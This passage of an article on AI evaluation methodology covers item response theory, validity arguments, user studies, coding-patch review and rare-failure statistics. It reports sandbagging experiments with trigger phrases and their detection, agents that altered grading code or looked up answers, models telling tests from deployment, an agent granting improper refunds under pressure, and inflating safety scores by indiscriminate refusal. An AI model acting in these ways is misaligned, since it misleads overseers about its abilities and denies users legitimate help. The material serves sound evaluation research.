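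Hardy and colleagues then estimated each model's general ability while allowing for its contributor, size and type of tuning. The new ranking correlated with the leaderboard at 0.86, and about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group. Some of that turnover would happen anyway, because the top 1% is a narrow band and every estimate contains error. Even so, a company that picks the top-ranked model is relying on the least stable part of the ranking.

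In the same study, models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, did better on the abilities specific to an instruction-following benchmark and worse on those specific to MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning. Hardy and colleagues cautiously suggest that tuning a model to follow instructions may impair this kind of reasoning. That is a claim about change within one model, but the data compare different models. The estimated difference on MuSR was also much less reliable than the one on instruction-following (0.47 against 0.99, where 1 is best). A developer could test the suggestion by running MuSR on one model before and after instruction tuning.

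### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the same approach to safety. They gave 192 chat models the 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and collected one answer per item. They then fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, which gave each chat model eight ability estimates, and looked for common factors in the estimates for the 134 models with complete results.

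One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, and in the opposite direction OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, which rewards truthful answers, and Do-Not-Answer, which rewards refusing harmful requests |
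| Contextual harm | AdvBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which covers health |

The evidence against a single safety factor is strong, but it is less certain that there are three. One common criterion favoured two factors, and another was not satisfied by any number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" to be robust.

These correlations help predict how a new model of the same general kind will do. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so a model's HarmBench ability can be used to predict its SORRY-Bench ability with a typical error less than half as large as the spread among models. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging the three scores would therefore partly cancel out the trait they share.

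Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that a model can raise its overall safety score by refusing more requests indiscriminately. This is plausible, because more of the benchmarks reward refusing than answering. But the negative correlations come from models that different companies trained in different ways, so they do not show that any one model must score worse on one kind of benchmark to score better on the other. A developer might make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones.

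### Equal abilities, different answers

The 134 models form 8,911 possible pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether a 40-item test could distinguish the two models on at least one benchmark. It could not for 41 pairs, of which 24 were versions or sizes from the same vendor and 17 came from different vendors. Yet the models in these 41 pairs got different results on a median of 1,052 items, about 21% of the 5,067 left after the researchers removed unusable ones. Every one of the 8,911 pairs differed on at least 284 items.

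This is compatible with equal ability. If two models independently pass an item with probability p, their results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 21% when p is 88%. As with the 73% in the Rasch example, the 88% could be each model's own pass probability or the share of equally able models that pass. Only in the first case should two runs of the same model differ as often as runs of two equally able models.

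Local homogeneity is psychologists' term for the assumption that the two probabilities are the same. Borsboom and colleagues point out that this assumption does not follow from the rest of the statistical model and that nobody can test it in people. A tester would have to ask someone the same question repeatedly and erase their memory of it each time, which Borsboom and colleagues call "intermediate brainwashing". With a language model, the tester can ask the question in a new session each time.

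Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reran 16 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve their models, on 500 items each. On Do-Not-Answer, a median of 2.8% of an endpoint's results changed between runs. On TruthfulQA, the figure was 25%, probably partly because the scoring method measures how similar an answer is to reference answers, so a small change in wording can change whether the answer passes.

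Some of the 1,052 differences are therefore noise. Reruns of one model would differ on about 140 items if all eight benchmarks were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, and on about 1,270 if all were as unstable as TruthfulQA. Still, 13 of the 14 distinct models in the rerun experiment clearly differed more from other models than from their own earlier answers. So at least part of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in which items each model passes, and local homogeneity fails to that extent. The experiment used a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word and so reduces variation between runs. A model may differ from itself more often at the settings customers use.

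The same study found that very short adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the answers so far, could recover a model's ability. With about ten items, these tests ranked models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, likewise cut the number of items by at least 80% on every benchmark where a short test could rank models accurately enough.

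A developer who wants to check a model every day during training can save a lot of money by running only ten HarmBench items. But the developer then has to estimate the model's answers to the other 286 items in the study from the behaviour of other models, which works only if the new model resembles them.

### Person-fit statistics

Person-fit statistics check for that resemblance. They measure how surprising a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Suppose that a model of a certain ability should pass four items with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%, and that it passes two of them. The probability of passing the two easy items and failing the two hard ones is

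0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 52%

The probability of the reverse pattern is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04%

Both patterns give a score of two out of four, and the Rasch model assigns them the same ability. An AI model with the second pattern may have memorised the hard items, or something may have interfered with its answers to the easy ones.

The statistic that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, l_z, puts this on a standard scale. With L for the natural logarithm of the pattern's probability,

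l_z = (L − expected L) / (standard deviation of L)

In the example, a test-taker who behaves as the IRT model predicts would have an expected L of −1.65, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Low values of l_z are suspicious. The first pattern has an L of −0.66, which gives an l_z of 0.8, while the second has an L of −7.82, which gives an l_z of −5.1.

The researchers tried this on models they had instructed to misrepresent themselves, which is known as sandbagging. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction to be cautious applied to every HarmBench item in some runs, only to the model's weakest category of harm in others, and only when a certain phrase appeared in others. The researchers flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a cut-off that also flags 10% of genuine models.

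The person-fit statistic flagged 28 of the 31 runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category and 29 of the 30 in which a phrase triggered the caution, but only 11 of the 31 in which the model was cautious on every item. The statistic detects unusual patterns of answers, and a model that becomes stricter on every item gives the same pattern as one that is genuinely strict.

To catch those runs, the researchers estimated each model's ability again with 40 items and checked whether the new estimate differed from its earlier one by more than measurement error would explain. This check flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every item, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds of run.

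These rates may not carry over to models trained to misrepresent themselves, because training could produce subtler changes than a prompt does. The cut-off also flags one genuine model in ten, so a low l_z is a reason to examine a model more closely rather than proof of sandbagging. A normal l_z is weak reassurance too, because it means only that the model's answers look like those of other models with similar ability. Both models in a pair that disagree on 1,052 items can have a normal l_z.

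### What reruns can and cannot settle

People remember a test and get tired of it, whereas anyone with access to a model can give it the same item fifty times. Research within one model is therefore inexpensive and avoids much of what makes individuals hard to study in psychology. A developer who wonders whether refusing more harmful requests would make a model less helpful with harmless ones can make that model stricter and run both benchmarks again, rather than infer the answer from 134 other models.

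The experimenter still has to decide what should vary, such as the item, the prompt or the training, because different kinds of variation can produce different correlations. For example, models that write longer answers might be more accurate on average. Within one of these models, the longer answers may be less accurate, because the model writes more when a problem is hard. Instructing the same model to write more on a given problem might still raise its accuracy. A user deciding whether to trust an unusually long answer needs to know how length relates to accuracy among that model's answers, while a developer deciding whether to ask for longer answers needs to know whether the instruction improves accuracy.

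Repeating a test does not remove every error either. A scorer that wrongly rejects a correct answer may reject it on all fifty runs. The evaluator also learns little about the next item from fifty runs of one item, and must either run more tests or rely on how other models behave.

Anyone who relies on reruns also assumes that the model stays the same. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, one endpoint's results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from its results two months earlier, although resampling would explain only 2.0%. The endpoint's behaviour had changed under the same name, so in Molenaar's terms the process was not stationary. A company that uses a hosted model can save the model's answers to a fixed set of items and repeat those items every few weeks. If the answers change more than they do between ordinary reruns, the company's earlier tests may no longer describe the model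 it is using.

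## From test conditions to a particular deployment

Rerunning a test shows how a model does under the test's conditions, but a buyer needs to know how it will do under different ones. Suppose a clinic wants a model to triage patients, which means reading their messages and deciding how urgently each one needs care. The vendor reports that the model chose the right level of urgency for 90% of 500 written cases. The clinic's manager would like to conclude that the model can triage patients at this clinic.

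### From a score to a decision

Kane's approach is to write out each inference between the score and the conclusion, then look for evidence for each one. The clinic's argument has four:

| Inference | What the manager concludes | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model really chose the right level in 90% of the 500 cases | Doctors agree with the answer key, and the marking rule accepts every correct answer | The key contains errors, or the model found the answers online |
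| Generalisation | It would get about 90% of similar written cases right | A large and preferably random sample of such cases | The 500 cases are variations on a few dozen |
| Extrapolation | It would get about 90% of this clinic's patients right | Results with real patients, here or somewhere similar | Patients leave out symptoms that the written cases mention |
| Decision | The clinic should use the model | The harm each kind of error does, and how well staff manage without the model | The errors are mostly missed emergencies |

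Each inference depends on the one before it, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. The decision can be wrong even if all the earlier inferences are sound, because a model that is right for 98% of patients may miss every emergency.

The scoring inference can fail badly, although it may look like the safest one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent to change bookings and the agent must follow the airline's policy. They used AI judges to search the logs, which record everything an agent received and did, and then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database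 or the grading.

Removing the faulty half of the tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the models must have averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The search for faulty tasks began with those that almost every agent failed, so it was better suited to finding tasks that wrongly fail agents than tasks that wrongly pass them.

Scores can be too high as well. Kirgis and colleagues collect examples from other evaluations in which agents found the answers in online blogs, read a later version of the code they were supposed to fix, or altered the code that graded them. They argue that such shortcuts matter even when the agent completes the task, because a benchmark exists to predict later behaviour, and a success that depended on a shortcut may not be repeated if the setting changes slightly. An agent deployed in a clinic, for example, won't find the answers for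 its patients on a blog.

Log analysis can take a lot of computation, because a single log can run to a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) and AI judges have to read it several times while the evaluator refines the instructions. The judges also make mistakes, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking their labels against human ones on logs that nobody used to write the instructions. They argue that the method is still worthwhile, because spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from running the benchmark again.

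### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start instead with the claim that someone wants to make. They first ask whether the claim is about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, or a criterion, meaning something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook. They then ask whether the evaluator measured that same thing. If not, they ask whether the score predicts the criterion directly or only through a construct.

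The answers determine which of five kinds of validity need the most attention:

- Content validity: the test covers the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: scores predict an outcome or agree with an accepted standard.
- Construct validity: the test measures the intended construct.
- External validity: the results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity: using the results in this way has acceptable effects.

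The framework's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer who claims only that a model can answer questions of this kind mainly has to show content and external validity. A claim about answering scientific questions in general also needs criterion validity, for example a correlation with real graduate exams, which the paper that introduced GPQA does not report. A claim about general reasoning needs evidence of all five kinds of validity. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers based on this framework, reduces it to asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

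Under the framework, how often the model agrees with the clinic's doctors is a criterion, so the manager can measure it without settling whether the model has "medical reasoning". A vendor could support the claim by showing that benchmark scores predict agreement with doctors, even without the sort of network that Freiesleben wants. But such evidence is usually a correlation across models, so the model the clinic buys could still agree with its doctors much less often than its score predicts.

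Kane's chain and this framework are compatible, but the framework is more useful for deciding how much evidence a claim needs, and the chain for finding where an argument fails. Salaudeen and colleagues treat the decision as a separate procedure, in which the people responsible agree on how much risk they will accept, demand stronger evidence where errors could do more harm, review the evidence together and publish their reasons. The same score could then justify using a model in a puzzle game but not in a clinic.

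### Reweighting for a different mix of cases

The simplest obstacle to extrapolation is that a deployment has a different mix of cases from the test. If the evaluator knows the model's accuracy on each type of case, and the share of each type in the deployment, the expected accuracy is

expected accuracy = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_k a_k

where a_i is the accuracy on type i and w_i is that type's share of the deployment mix. The shares add up to 1.

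Suppose Model A gets 95% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones right, while Model B gets 90% and 55%. On a test with 80% easy cases, the results are

Model A: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%

Model B: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55 = 83%

A specialist clinic sees the opposite mix, with 20% easy cases:

Model A: 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40 = 51%

Model B: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 55 = 62%

Model A leads by one point on the test but trails by 11 points in the clinic, although neither model has changed. The two models score the same when a quarter of cases are hard. A buyer who knows this can choose correctly from a rough estimate of the mix, unless the share of hard cases is close to 25%. If one model were better on both easy and hard cases, it would lead whatever the mix.

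Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when types of cases that were rare in the test are common in the deployment. If the test had 80 easy and 20 hard cases, the standard error of Model A's 84% would be about 3 percentage points. For the reweighted 51% it would be about 9 points, because the 20 hard cases carry four-fifths of the weight. If the test had no cases of some type, such as children, there is no accuracy figure for that type to use in the formula.

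The formula assumes that the model's accuracy on each type is the same in the deployment as on the test. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components, so reweighting will always predict between 40% and 95% for Model A. If something about the clinic makes every case harder, the true accuracy could be below 40%.

### When the task itself changes

A randomised experiment on medical advice shows how large that error can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly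 assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would, such as internet search. They collected 600 responses from each group.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the best course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

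People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Reweighting could not have predicted this. The participants worked on the same ten scenarios as the models, in roughly equal proportions, so adjusting for the mix would still give about 95% for relevant conditions. But the task changed, because a model working alone received a complete description, while in the experiment it had to get the information from a person, who then had to use the reply.

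Both steps went wrong. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when they worked alone. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Even when a relevant condition came up, many participants did not include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

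A clinic could not have predicted this from either of two tests that used no human participants. The first used 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it for that scenario gave a correct answer. In the second, Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people. With ten scenarios per model, the data cannot rule out a modest relationship, but they give no reason to rely on one.

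The three models date from 2024, and a newer model that asks better questions might lose less information. The participants were not ill, so they may have been calmer or less careful than real patients. The gap at a particular clinic may therefore differ from 60 points. But testing a newer model on exam questions would not show whether it has closed the gap, because exam questions do not require it to question anyone.

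### Code that passes the tests

In coding, researchers have compared benchmark scores with a more realistic standard on the same tasks. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents 500 real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on the code they write. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines whether the projects would accept that code. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for three of the projects. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or an AI model.

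Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it. The adjusted figure is useful for comparing AI with human programmers, but a manager predicting how many patches reviewers will approve needs the raw one.

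Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem. The opposite error, in which a patch fails the automated tests but maintainers would have accepted it, was rare in this sample, occurring for only one of the 27 problems they checked. Tests can still be too strict elsewhere. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that projects write their tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works.

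Subtracting 24 points from every coding score would not be a reliable correction, because the gap varies by project and model. It was 18 points for one project and 23 for another, and GPT-5's code quality was notably worse than that of the Anthropic models. A buyer who subtracted the same number from every model's score would keep the benchmark's ranking, even where maintainers would prefer a different model.

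Whether a single patch is good enough to accept depends partly on who reviews it, as the 68% figure shows. The setting was also artificial, because maintainers did not have their usual automated checks and the AI models could not respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may have a smaller gap.

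### How common these failures are

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which a system did well on its benchmark but fell short in use. It sorts the failures into three types. In "proxy displacement", evaluators measure something convenient in place of what matters. For example, in one study about 40% of the programs that the coding assistant Copilot wrote had a known type of security weakness, which functional tests do not detect. In "temporal collapse", evaluators treat performance with the AI's help as lasting ability, as when students complete more assignments but may learn less. In "distributional concealment", averages hide bad results for some groups, as when learning software raises the average test score but weaker students gain less.

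One of the healthcare cases resembles the clinic's situation. Many hospitals adopted a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after its developer reported good internal results. When researchers tested it on other patients, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients.

These cases show that extrapolation can fail in many fields, but not how often it does, because Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for failures. Several of the systems, including the sepsis model, are older and not generative AI. The evidence is also uneven. The case about AI-written study summaries relies on memory research and a plausible guess that summaries interfere with memory, rather than on results from a deployment.

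Their proposed remedy is to measure the change in what people can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before, or without it

Mondal and Bhardwaj would calculate this separately for each kind of user and goal. The calculation matters for the clinic's decision because a model could give patients good advice and still be no better than the nurse who answers the phone now. The control group in the medical experiment made this kind of comparison possible.

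The airline logs show that a deployment can also expose a weakness that doesn't appear in a benchmark's total score. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer keeps pressing the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, but an airline with many persistent customers would still have good reason to prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

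### Finding evidence closer to the deployment

A clinic can look for better evidence in existing data before it collects any of its own. Reweighting needs results for each type of case, but companies usually publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every item, the model's response, the score and the test conditions. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

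Such data can reveal problems that a total score would not show. One benchmark in the archive tests deduction with puzzles like this: wolves are afraid of mice, and Emily is a wolf, so what is Emily afraid of? The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to pass them. The correct answer was "sheep" for all 240 items in one group and "wolf" for 326 of 329 items in another. The models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name, and their scores partly reflected that instead of deduction.

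Publishing item-level data takes relatively little work per evaluation, since the responses already exist and only need to be converted, checked and uploaded. Maintaining a shared archive takes continuing work and money. Publication also makes test items more likely to end up in training data, which would inflate later scores. To reduce this risk, the paper suggests keeping some items secret, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying release. The main limitation for a buyer such as the clinic is that the model it is considering may be missing, since each dataset in OpenEval has results from between 11 and 252 models.

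With so many items available, finding the relevant ones is the next difficulty. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this. The user describes a use case in ordinary words, and an LLM writes three example test items for it. The tool then finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark collections, and another LLM removes those that are clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

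The results can show that a benchmark covers less than its name suggests. When Diddee and colleagues searched for items about writing functions in Python, an AI judge considered 87% of the results relevant. For the programming language Go, the figure was 10%. A company that writes its software in Go can therefore learn in a few seconds that a high "coding" score is mostly evidence about other languages.

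The tool is least accurate for concrete applications, where deployers need it most. Among the top 20 results, 56% were at least partly relevant for applications such as tips for winter gardening, compared with 89% for broad topics such as law. Model rankings can also differ between items on the same topic. Models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on passage-completion items about it. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in format, scoring and what the items actually require. The search takes almost no effort, but someone who knows the intended use has to read the results, and the clinic would then have to run its candidate models on the items worth keeping.

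Neither method helps if no existing item resembles the real task. The benchmarks may contain thousands of medical exam questions and no messages from worried patients, and then the clinic has to run a test of its own. For a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the number of cases it needs is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the accuracy it expects. For an expected accuracy of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points,

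n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

The number of cases needed rises quickly as the margin narrows, from 384 for a margin of 3 points to about 3,460 for a margin of 1 point. The clinic would also need 384 cases for a 5-point margin if the accuracy turned out to be near 50%.

Most of the work is in establishing the right answers. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on every case, 138 cases take 46 hours of their time. That is a lot for a small clinic, but modest compared with the harm from a triage system that doesn't work. A clinic that can manage only 30 or 40 cases can still learn something by combining them with wider data.

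The formula assumes a random sample of the patients who will use the system, and those patients should go through the whole process. If the clinic tests the model on tidy summaries written by nurses, it repeats the mistake of testing models without users. Patients should type their own messages, and the clinic should record what they do after reading the reply. A doctor should check the advice before anyone acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so the test should also look like normal use to the model.

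Even a well-run local test gives little information about rare groups. If 2% of patients are emergencies, a random sample of 138 patients will contain about three emergencies. To estimate accuracy on emergencies to within 5 percentage points, the clinic would need 138 emergencies, which means waiting for about 6,900 patients. Instead, it could select past emergencies from its records and reweight the results, but those records contain a doctor's notes rather than the patient's own first message.

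Suppose the model gets 124 of the 138 patients right. The manager has direct evidence that it is right for roughly 85% to 95% of this clinic's patients, which no public benchmark could have provided. This is close to what the manager wanted to know about the deployment as a single case, but it is still an average when applied to the next patient. The clinic will also have to measure it again if the vendor updates the model or patients start speaking their messages instead of typing them.

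## Safety and alignment evaluations: rare failures and behaviour that changes under test

A triage model that is wrong about one patient in ten may still be worth using if a nurse catches its mistakes. Other failures do serious harm the first time they happen, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or deleting a company's only backups. Suppose a model fails in this way once in 100,000 requests, for an average score of 99.999%. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of showing no failures, but a million requests will produce about ten.

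Safety benchmarks mostly report averages of this kind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 of them and finds that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those justify their scale. The other 174 would give the same score to a model with ten rude replies as to one with ten sets of weapon instructions.

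### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, an evaluator can still work out how high the failure rate might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

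p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a failure, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, and even at that rate a million uses would have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. It also applies only to the whole mix of requests. If one kind of request makes up 1% of the mix, that kind could fail up to 30% of the time without raising the overall rate above 0.3%.

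The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble actual use. If the test contains only English prompts and half the users write in Swahili, the limit of 3,000 failures does not apply to them.

### What a clean result can prove

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from such a test. The test must include enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance (statistical sufficiency). Its prompts must represent those the model will receive in use (distributional validity). The model's good behaviour must also extend beyond the test's prompts, so that passing reflects more than a learned reaction to certain phrases (structural generalisation).

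Kaur checked the sample sizes of eight public test suites against the first condition. If a developer halved a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference, called the test's power, would range from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. It would be 22.6% for AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

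Showing that one model's rate is low takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. Kaur calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would get through a test without a single harmful answer:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
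| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to test for a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for 0.1%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. They can provide good evidence about common harms, but they would need to be ten to more than a hundred times larger to do so for rare ones.

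The same paper asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The answer depends on how much more likely the result is from a safer model. For 520 clean prompts and a choice between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

(0.99 / 0.995)^520 = 0.07

The odds of the higher rate therefore fall by a factor of about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by 0.77, so it is hardly any evidence against the higher rate.

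Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because an unsafe model had a 10% chance of resisting and an acceptable one had a 90% chance. Kaur estimates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide that much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a campaign succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones. They can estimate its success against unsafe models by trying it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

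These calculations use assumed harm rates, because published estimates are scarce. They also treat the prompts as independent, although test designers often write many variations on one template. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of independent prompts is roughly

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If AdvBench's 520 prompts were built from templates, with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. A campaign in which an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, counts as one trial.

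Reports can also be unclear about what was counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four problematic cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users see individual responses, but as Kaur points out, the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were problematic. Each prompt has its own probability of failure, just as each item has its own pass probability, and a count of flagged prompts doesn't show those differences.

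### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses differences between queries to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will almost always look safe when an evaluator runs it once. But it is more worrying than a query with a probability of 1 in a billion, and a forecast can use this difference before any failure has occurred.

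The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a rarer query, such as the riskiest in 100,000, and convert its score back to a probability.

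The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in queries has multiplied −ln p by 0.75. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same:

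| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln p for the riskiest query | 9.21 | 6.91 | 5.18 | 3.89 |
| Its elicitation probability | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.56% | 2.1% |

In the forecast, the riskiest of 100,000 queries fails about one time in 50, although no query in the test failed more than about once in 1,000. This gives a developer a reason to look for that query before release, but the forecast does not identify it.

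Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In a test that used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

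For most of these experiments, the team measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that is quick to calculate. A model can usually give harmful information in many different words, so this probability may be much lower than the probability that the model gives the information in any useful form.

A later paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analysed the method's errors mathematically. The method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer mistake, but it can underestimate risk when deployment includes a rare kind of query with a high failure rate and the test happens to contain none. The paper proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast, which reduced the forecasting error in two small experiments, a password game and a simulated grid world. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal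 and colleagues, addresses the related problem of measuring the rare harmful responses that a model gives to a single query.

Jones and colleagues' forecast, like the rule of three, relies on the assumption that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. The method can therefore correct for too few test queries, but not for unrepresentative ones.

### Comparing tests with real use

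Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. In word-use similarity, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the users' queries. A measure based on meaning gave nearly the same result.

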